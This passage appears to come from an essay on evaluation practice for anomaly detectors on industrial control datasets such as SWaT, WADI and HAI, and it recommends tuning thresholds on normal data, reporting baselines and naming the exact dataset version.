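and the detector would never raise an alarm.

Removing variables can have a similar effect. Wolsing and colleagues left out seven of SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators because those seven didn't keep to their training patterns, which only later data can show. Sarfraz and colleagues tested a range check with no margin on all 51, and its F1 was 0.231, against 0.78 for MinMax. The margin and the removal of the start-up period probably account for part of this difference, so these scores don't show how much removing the seven variables contributed.

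It is fairer to set the threshold on normal data alone. For example, before opening the attack file, a team could hold back the last two days of normal operation and choose the lowest threshold that gives no more than one false alarm a day. If a method needs attacks for tuning, the team can tune on some whole attacks and score on others, which HAI's separate test files make easy.

Papers would also be more useful if they reported the result for a typical setting and the number of settings tried alongside the best score. They could list which attacks the detector found, how long each took to detect, and how many false alarms occurred per day, since readers can calculate most other summaries from those. Results for a detector that always raises an alarm, one that assigns random scores, and a range check, all evaluated under the same rules, would show how much of the score was due to the new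 method.

Finally, papers need to specify exactly which version of the dataset they used. PCA's F1 on WADI was 0.501 with 127 variables and 0.655 with 112, and Sarfraz and colleagues found that papers often use a subset without listing its sensors. The share of attack rows also differs between the two versions (9.5% and 5.3%), so the missing columns may not be the only reason for the higher score.
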